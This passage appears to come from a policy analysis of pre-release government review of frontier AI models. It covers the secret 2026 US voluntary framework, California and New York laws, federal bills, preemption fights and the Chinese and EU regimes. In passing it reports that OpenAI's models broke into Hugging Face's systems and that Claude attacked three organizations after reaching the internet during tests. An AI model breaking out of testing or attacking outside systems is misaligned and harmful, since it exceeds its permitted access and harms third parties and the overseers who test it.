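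Clause 3(c) provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory requirement for licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. Frazier and Rozenshtein took the same words in the draft to mean that the order could not become a licensing regime. That seems a little too strong, because the clause limits how officials may read Section 3 but does not stop them from using other laws, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority. Section 5 also says that the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that thought officials were running a de facto licensing system would have to sue under some other law. A later president could also replace the order.

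The White House stressed the program's limits on the day of the signing. In a social media post that O'Brien quotes, it said "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and warned that such oversight would harm free speech and innovation. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration was belatedly rebuilding something it had hastily dismantled in its first year.

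### The August framework

The order left most practical questions to the framework. By early July, officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The resulting seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", is dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny, a small news site that cites the government's list of records.

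Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor reported that these companies had not seen the framework's details before a White House briefing on August 4. Both reports could be right if the companies saw an early version that officials later changed. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the briefing, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

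Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mainly from people who were briefed on it and spoke to Axios. They said that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies would take part in each review. The models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them.

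During the 30 days, employees would have limited access to the model. Axios did not specify whether these are the government's employees or the developer's, and the difference matters to the race argument. Limiting access for government staff would protect the model from theft without burdening the developer. But if the limits apply to the developer's staff, they could stop researchers from using their best model to build the next one, which would delay development as well as release.

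Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Examiners would then test nearly the same system that customers would use, which avoids some of the trouble that testers had with an unfinished version of o1. But a developer that submits a model earlier can finish its safeguards and prepare for the launch during the review, while one whose model is ready to sell spends more of the 30 days waiting.

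The framework doesn't cover open models, including American ones, or restrict them after release. Since the most capable open models are mostly Chinese, some experts thought this would help China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

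American closed models face a wait that Chinese open models do not, but a voluntary program could hardly have included Chinese companies, which have no reason to seek the American government's approval. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3. He described limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing. Exempting American open models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can withdraw a closed model if someone finds a dangerous flaw, but it can't recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. The exemption also gives companies that want to avoid review a reason to release their models openly.

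### Who has read it

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete and acknowledged that it was unclassified, but told Axios this didn't mean the administration was "going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day people familiar with the plans said that only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Semafor reported that administration officials nevertheless told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

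By September few people had seen the framework, and officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). On September 9 a coalition of 28 organizations (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*) asked Trump to publish it. The signers ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to lead, they accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for security. They also argued that more public discussion would help the government keep its lead over China.

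The coalition's main economic objection was that secrecy favors the largest companies. Stan (2026) took up the same point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that has read the rules can plan its launch dates, prepare the secure environment and logs, and tell investors what to expect, while a new competitor has to guess. If the large companies also help choose the trusted partners, they can offer favored customers something a smaller company can't.

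This objection is fairly strong for companies close to building a frontier model and for businesses that want to become trusted partners, but weaker for most small developers. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework, according to Axios' sources, and open-source developers are exempt. They can release models without waiting for the government, while OpenAI and Anthropic may wait a month. Some may still want the review because a government test could reassure customers, but they can't easily volunteer for a process they haven't seen.

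There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark itself secret, because if it were public, developers could train models to do well on it and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But these risks do not justify withholding the procedures. On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask for the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms on which they take part and the program's legal authority. The request expressly left out the classified thresholds. Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

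Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that the delay was itself harmful because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so information about the rules soon goes out of date. It contrasted the government's silence with the public response after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and two independent organizations published their own analysis. Safety researchers still could not tell whether the government's review would test for that kind of behavior.

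The lawsuit has produced little so far. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement about the key documents. But The Information reported that the government declined to produce them on October 30. It withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages that included the framework.

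The government withheld the framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 of the Act. Exemption 1 covers classified national security information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. Perhaps officials classified part of it later, or the official was speaking imprecisely. Exemption 5 protects communications within the government. A court might question its use too, because the White House had already gone through the framework with a group of companies. No public release has been reported since.

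### Whether voluntary review turns into licensing

For Sacks's warning about licensing to come true, four things must happen. Developers must find it too risky to refuse review. Taking part must then become what customers, courts and agencies expect of a responsible company. Officials must start using the review to decide whether a model can be released, and finally their permission must become a formal requirement. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be 24%, so someone could think every step likely and still expect the prediction to fail. Review could also become mandatory in practice without becoming licensing.

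The evidence from the summer of 2026 is strongest on the risks of refusing to take part. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Forlini notes that the government had worked with three leading developers on new models before the framework existed. After imposing export controls on two Anthropic models in June, the government helped the company strengthen the models' security. Anthropic's experience gave other developers a reason to avoid a dispute with the government. OpenAI worked closely with officials before the general release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given officials early access to a cybersecurity model.

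Yet taking part doesn't show whether a company feared refusing or welcomed the review. These three had already agreed to CAISI testing, and all praised the June order. A refusal would be more revealing, but no developer is publicly known to have refused. The Federation of American Scientists' memo warns instead that developers may stay away because they can't inspect the tests or check that the NSA treats everyone alike. Semafor found similar concern in the industry that companies outside the briefing might not opt in. By the end of June, refusing was probably too risky for the few developers that build the most capable closed models and deal regularly with the government. Smaller companies seem to have much more freedom to refuse.

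There is less evidence that review has become an expected standard. Ropes & Gray argues that voluntary programs with many participants tend to become "de facto standards of care". When a court decides whether a company was careless, it may look at the precautions that similar companies take. If a model caused damage and its developer had skipped a review that all its competitors went through, the injured party's lawyers would certainly raise this. The law firm Steptoe also expects participants to be rewarded, for example with less scrutiny from regulators or faster government purchasing. Both firms sell advice to companies with these concerns, and neither was describing something that had already happened. Secrecy also makes such a standard harder to establish, because customers can't easily insist on compliance with rules they aren't allowed to read.

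Several critics think officials already decide which models come out. Protect Democracy's complaint describes "a secret de facto regulatory regime" in which the government determines which models developers may release, when and to whom. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October on the legal site Lawfare, gives a similar description. People who want more safety testing and people who want less regulation therefore reached the same conclusion, but none of them could rely on a published text, so they had to infer a good deal from what the government did in June.

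Those events are limited evidence for Sacks's prediction. The government acted against Anthropic under export-control law, which it would have had without the order, and it lifted the controls on June 30. Officials could therefore already keep a model from the public without voluntary review. Review may still make that power easier to use, because officials who have spent a month with a model will know more about its dangers before the launch, when stopping a release disrupts fewer customers. A developer deciding whether to submit a model has to consider that the government could use the examiners' findings as the basis for an order against it.

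The last step, a formal requirement, has not happened, and in September the administration moved away from one. After a meeting with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, this meant the United States would stay with self-regulation. The administration would have had little reason to promote the agreement if it were quietly preparing a licensing system, although a single serious attack could change its mind.

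Clause 3(c) also makes the order a poor basis for licensing. Protect Democracy complains that the government has never named a statute that authorizes the framework. A program that companies really are free to refuse needs little legal authority, but requiring permission before release would need much more, most obviously from Congress.

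## Binding rules in Congress and the US states

Congress has not passed a law requiring anyone to examine frontier models before release, but California and New York have passed safety laws for the companies that build them. A binding rule can require a developer to report to the government, publish a safety plan, test a model, or hold back a dangerous one. Testing a model or holding it back can delay its release, but a company can write a plan or report while training the model. The race argument should therefore be weaker against rules that require only plans or reports, though opponents have used it against both kinds.

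### Biden's reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in October 2023. Section 4.2 covered general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protections against theft of finished models, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to look for flaws.

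Until the department chose a better threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. A cluster at that limit, running at full capacity, would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The order gave officials no power to approve models, and developers did not have to wait for a government response. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, companies only had to hand over results from any red-team tests they had already run on certain dangers. The order also appealed to American leadership and treated building safeguards as part of it.

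In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they accused of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it in January 2025 and told his agencies to plan for continued American dominance in AI (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The race argument was a weak objection to a reporting requirement, because reporting need not delay anything. Opponents could reasonably worry that reporting would grow into approval, or that a government file on every advanced model would attract spies. But the Commerce Department only proposed its detailed reporting rule in September 2024 and never finished it, so companies had little experience of the burden.

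### California's two bills

California's legislature passed a much stronger measure, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could help cause a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack or a cyberattack doing $500 million in damage. The bill would have barred release if the risk was unreasonable. It would also have required a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. The state would not have tested models or approved their release, but the attorney general could have sued developers.

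OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener. The company argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to American competitiveness and national security, and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so leaving would not exempt them. A Chinese company selling its model in California would therefore have had the same duties, though the state could hardly have enforced them against a model that anyone can download. Wiener also cited support from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, and argued that testing for catastrophic harm could only help national security.

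Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and his veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out models based on their size and cost, when smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The industry's opposition probably influenced him, but the veto is weak evidence that fear of a foreign rival stopped the bill.

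Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of any role outside evaluators played. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law doesn't require government testing or let California block a model's release.

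Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that it would prefer federal rules but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected that the law would encourage 50 different state systems that startups could not afford to comply with. His objection did not involve China.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act initially resembled SB 1047 but was closer to SB 53 in its final form. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. A political fund backed by the firm later warned that such laws would help China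 win. Assemblyman Alex Bores, the sponsor, replied that the bill mostly required what the leading developers had already promised to do.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite dropped the act's strongest provision, a ban on risky releases, but kept a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect in January 2027. The race argument may have contributed to the ban's removal, though the wish to match California would also explain it.

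### One rule or no rule

By then, opponents of state laws had a second argument, which was more about the number of rules than their content. They argued that many different state laws slow developers down, that this helps China, and that the federal government should therefore override the states. Trump made this argument in a social media post in November 2025, when he wrote that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race."

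The case for a single national rule is reasonable. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so a large state with strict laws can in effect set the rules for people in other states, who did not elect its legislators. States also lack the classified information that some tests require. At the May 2025 Senate hearing on the AI race, Altman said he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulations.

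The delay depends on how much the laws differ as well as how many there are. Suppose ten states each require a safety plan that takes 20 days to write. If one plan satisfies all ten, a company spends 20 days on it and can write it while the model is still in training. If each state requires a different plan and the same people write them one after another, the company spends 200 days. New York copied much of California's law, so frontier developers are currently much closer to the 20-day case.

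Even if all the premises are true, they support having one rule, and a strict federal test would provide that as well as a mild one. Complaints about a patchwork don't justify an override that removes state laws without replacing them. Someone who wants no rule at all has to show that even a single rule would shrink the lead too much. That is the original race argument, and it needs its own evidence about delay.

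### The moratorium and the executive order

The 2025 moratorium was an override of this kind. It would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years without creating a federal safety standard for frontier models. Abiri treats it as the high point of the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win. The moratorium also went far beyond frontier models, threatening state laws that probably have very little effect on the American lead over China, such as those on faked images and automated hiring.

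The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but many Republicans outside the House disliked it. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep state laws that protect children and musicians. She and Cruz negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, but she then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. Still, warnings about China were not enough to get the moratorium through a Republican Senate.

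Republican leaders were promoting the idea again by November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). They failed to get it into the annual defense bill, and Trump acted without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025 described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

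Alan Butler, director of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. This seems right about the order itself, which is not a statute, though the government can still sue a state under existing federal law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state AI laws that conflict with them. EPIC said the commission lacked this power too.

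The commission's example was Colorado, whose 2024 AI law mainly dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not with frontier models. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have contributed, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the 2024 law, and Colorado had already postponed it once. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the commission's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

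### Compulsory testing in Congress

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, which could include code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds). Nobody could release such a system, open or closed, without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

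The bill would make review mandatory without creating a licensing system, since it sets no minimum score and gives the energy secretary no express power to reject a model. Licensing could follow, because the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements, to Congress within 360 days. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test, a serious weakness if the worry is delay. If "participate in the program" only means cooperating, a developer could release a model while tests were still running. If it means completing the tests, a department with too few examiners could delay a release for months. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* assumes that testing would come before release. The sponsors could answer much of the race argument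 by adding a time limit.

Hawley and Blumenthal also cited rivalry as a reason for review. Their list of incidents for testers to look for includes the risk that a foreign adversary could turn a system into a weapon. Hawley had already introduced a separate bill to stop American developers from advancing AI capabilities in China (Steptoe, 2026). His testing bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no action after that.

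In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

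Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. They would also file a report before releasing a model, according to a supporter quoted in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the government would not have to examine every model before its release. According to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, the bill defines catastrophic risk as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

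Obernolte said the bill would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He and his cosponsors also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and they used that argument for a single national rule to support a binding one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the bill the best AI safety legislation introduced anywhere but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

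The bill's effect on state laws was the hardest question. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Such duties make up much of the California and New York laws. One group that studies AI auditing asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that were more protective than the federal one. This would guard against a weak federal standard, but developers could again face several sets of rules, and someone would have to decide which laws counted as more protective.

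The strictest federal proposal of 2026 came from talks between Cruz, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). Developers would also be legally required to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. In return, states would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on some of those risks. Klobuchar wanted developers to test models with government experts, while Senator Maria Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to do the testing.

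Sacks gave one reason to do without such a law when he wrote in September that companies could slow down without anyone's permission and already faced massive liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. But liability applies only after the damage is done, and a small developer may not be able to pay for it. The lack of a statute also hurts companies. Garekar notes that the White House had to use export controls against Anthropic in June because there were no AI-specific safety laws.

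In public, the senators disagreed mainly over who would run the tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Cruz had canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

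### Which rules survived

| Measure | Main duty before or at release | Could the government stop a release? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Report to the government | No | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Assess the model and hold it back if too risky | Through the courts | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | No | In force since January 2026 |
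| RAISE Act, as signed | Publish a safety plan and a report on the model | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Take part in federal testing | Yes, if the developer does not comply | No action since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a safety plan and file a report | Yes, in an emergency | Under revision in November 2026 |
| Senate draft | Undetermined; Democrats want government testing | Yes, subject to court challenge | Talks stalled in September 2026 |

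Both laws that passed mainly require companies to publish information, while every measure that could have held back a model's release has failed or stalled. This is consistent with the race argument working best against rules that cause delay, but also with ordinary lobbying, since companies dislike delay whether or not they have a Chinese competitor. Biden's reporting requirement is an exception. It delayed nothing, yet Trump still revoked it, probably because he could do so with a signature, whereas ending SB 53 would take the California legislature, a court or an act of Congress.

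The difficulty of passing anything through Congress has kept compulsory testing from becoming law, but it also protected the state laws when supporters of the moratorium warned about China. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) points out that any bill will have to survive Trump's veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters of testing will need many Republican votes or the president's consent. They could offer to preempt some state laws in exchange, but senators failed to negotiate that bargain in September.

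## The same argument in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

The race argument depends on having a lead to protect, and only the United States has one in frontier AI. Other governments worry about catching up, losing investment or annoying an ally. The rules they might relax also often apply more to foreign companies than to their own. China, the European Union and the United Kingdom have all narrowed or postponed AI rules since 2023, and observers have blamed international competition each time. But they gave up quite different things, and China kept a compulsory check before launch that the United States has never had.

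### What China requires before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require companies whose services have "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" (translated in Carvao 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*) to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. These vague terms can cover almost any chatbot open to the public.

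The company tests its own model and sends the results to the regulator's local office, which can run its own tests before the national office completes the filing. An app that connects to a model already on file needs only a simpler local registration. Either way, the app has to show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, describes what the assessment should cover and lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

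The standard sets numerical pass marks. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and human reviewers must find at least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 of them acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions, so that developers can't pass by making a model refuse everything. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

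If most leading models wait only a few weeks, as Abiri reports, the usual Chinese wait is similar to the 30 days in Trump's order. The regulator publishes how many filings it completes but not how long each one takes. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 133 completed filings in September and October 2026, a little over two a day, which brought the total to 1,245. At that rate, about 130 services would be waiting at any time if each filing took 60 days, and nearly 400 if each took 180. Outsiders can't tell a 60-day wait from a 180-day one without knowing how many services are waiting.

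### How the 2023 draft became narrower

The Cyberspace Administration's first draft, published in April 2023, would have required companies to submit a security assessment to the regulator before offering any generative AI product to the public. The final version, published in July, requires this only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. It also exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

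Other duties became easier to meet. The draft required developers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which nobody can do for billions of web pages. The final text instead requires them to take effective measures to improve the data. It also calls for giving equal weight to development and security.

Abiri argues that the idea of a race limits regulatory ambition in China as well as in the United States. The timing fits this view, since the regulator wrote the draft a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Chinese companies were hurrying to produce an equivalent. So does the involvement of the agencies responsible for economic planning, science and industry, which were among those that joined the regulator in issuing the final version. But competition with America can also lead to more regulation. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues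 that China used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large companies toward core technologies such as AI.

There are other plausible reasons for the changes. Companies could have persuaded officials that some duties were technically impossible, or the economic agencies may have wanted growth regardless of what the Americans were doing. The Chinese regulator invited comments on the draft but did not publish which ones it accepted or why, so outsiders can compare the draft with the final measures but have to guess at the motive. By contrast, when Trump postponed his order in May 2026, reporters were able to find out who had telephoned him.

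### Stricter enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Chinese regulation has become stricter in some ways since then. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require companies to label AI-generated content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator punished apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI in 2026 for breaking labeling rules. It adds that a new version of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September, extends to AI agents and open-source models. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) also describes tighter enforcement and new rules for particular industries.

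The courts have been more lenient with developers. Under a Supreme People's Court opinion, a person harmed by generative AI software has to show that the provider was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to an official commentary, developers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. The fault requirement protects companies from automatic liability, but many countries use fault as the ordinary test, so it is weak evidence that the judges were thinking about a race with other countries.

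Chinese officials do not seem to believe that competing with the United States requires them to stop regulating. They added regulatory duties while Chinese developers were catching up.

### Whether China leaves its developers alone

Some American opponents of review cite China's restrictions on AI as a warning, although Trump wrongly denied in November 2026 that China has any. Turner Loesel of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Chinese regulators turned registration into licensing by withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology (Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). He fears that an American government with the same power would start by asking about cyberweapons and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. He prefers voluntary testing by CAISI.

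If Loesel is right about licensing, China's record is evidence against the race argument. Chinese developers came within about four to seven months of the American frontier while their government could veto their products, so requiring approval before launch evidently does not have to cripple an industry. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a Chinese company can train and use a new model internally without filing, and publishing a model for foreigners to download also seems to fall outside the rules. Chinese developers may also have caught up partly by copying American models.

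The Chinese assessment also tests for different things than the American one. Content control concerns what a model tells ordinary users about subjects the government wants to restrict, while safety testing of the kind CAISI does concerns what a model could do for an attacker, often with its safeguards removed. Whether a model will discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre doesn't show whether it could help a hacker break into a bank's systems.

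The pass marks show the difference too, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still meet the 90% requirement. That failure rate may be tolerable for biased or offensive remarks, but it would be alarming for questions about making nerve agents. The 2024 standard advises developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it sets no test for these dangers.

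Carvao counters that Washington's testing plans closely resemble a tool China already uses, since both governments want to see a model early, but he doesn't think the two systems are the same. That seems right. China has no known mandatory test for dangerous hacking skills, so an American developer facing one could fairly say that its Chinese competitors did not. But those competitors must meet compulsory requirements to launch public services at home, so it would be unfair to say that they launch their products without asking anyone.

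### Competitiveness and the EU's AI Act

European companies are well behind the leading AI developers, so the European version of the argument is that rules keep them from catching up. It came up while the EU was still writing its AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Two developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, stood to benefit.

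The three governments mostly lost. The Act became law in 2024 with binding duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that could pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

Competitiveness then became a larger theme in Brussels. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, criticized EU technology rules as too burdensome in a report on Europe's economy. In April 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published an action plan to make Europe a global leader in AI. Vance had already attacked excessive regulation while in Paris. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital laws and delay parts of the AI Act. EU legislators had provisionally agreed on the package's AI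 provisions by late May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Mills reports that the resulting law of July 2026 moved the deadlines for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI in products such as medical devices. The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was true, but a government less worried about competitiveness might have kept the deadlines and hurried the standards.

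The delay left the duties on frontier models in place. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful ones have had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's bans on some uses of AI also stayed, and its transparency rules began to apply on August 2, 2026.

The most likely explanation is that many European manufacturers, banks and employers would have had to comply with the high-risk rules, while the rules for the most powerful models apply mainly to American and Chinese companies. A European government that wants to help its own industry therefore has more reason to postpone the high-risk rules. The race argument also works differently for a rule on selling in Europe, because American developers have to follow it as much as French ones do. European companies can still lose out if foreign developers launch later in Europe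 to avoid the trouble of complying and leave them waiting for the best tools.

### The Commission's new powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, including the main American developers.

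This is a stronger set of powers than any American agency has under an AI-specific law, but developers do the required testing themselves and don't have to wait for the Commission to examine a model before launching it. Compliance therefore mostly takes up the developer's own staff time, unless the Commission orders a model off the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first companies to face these powers. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both, and the Cyprus News Agency's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026) carried Reuters' account the same day. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organizations after reaching the internet during tests. In October, the Commission had asked both companies for details, including whether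 the breaches affected any EU-based organizations.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

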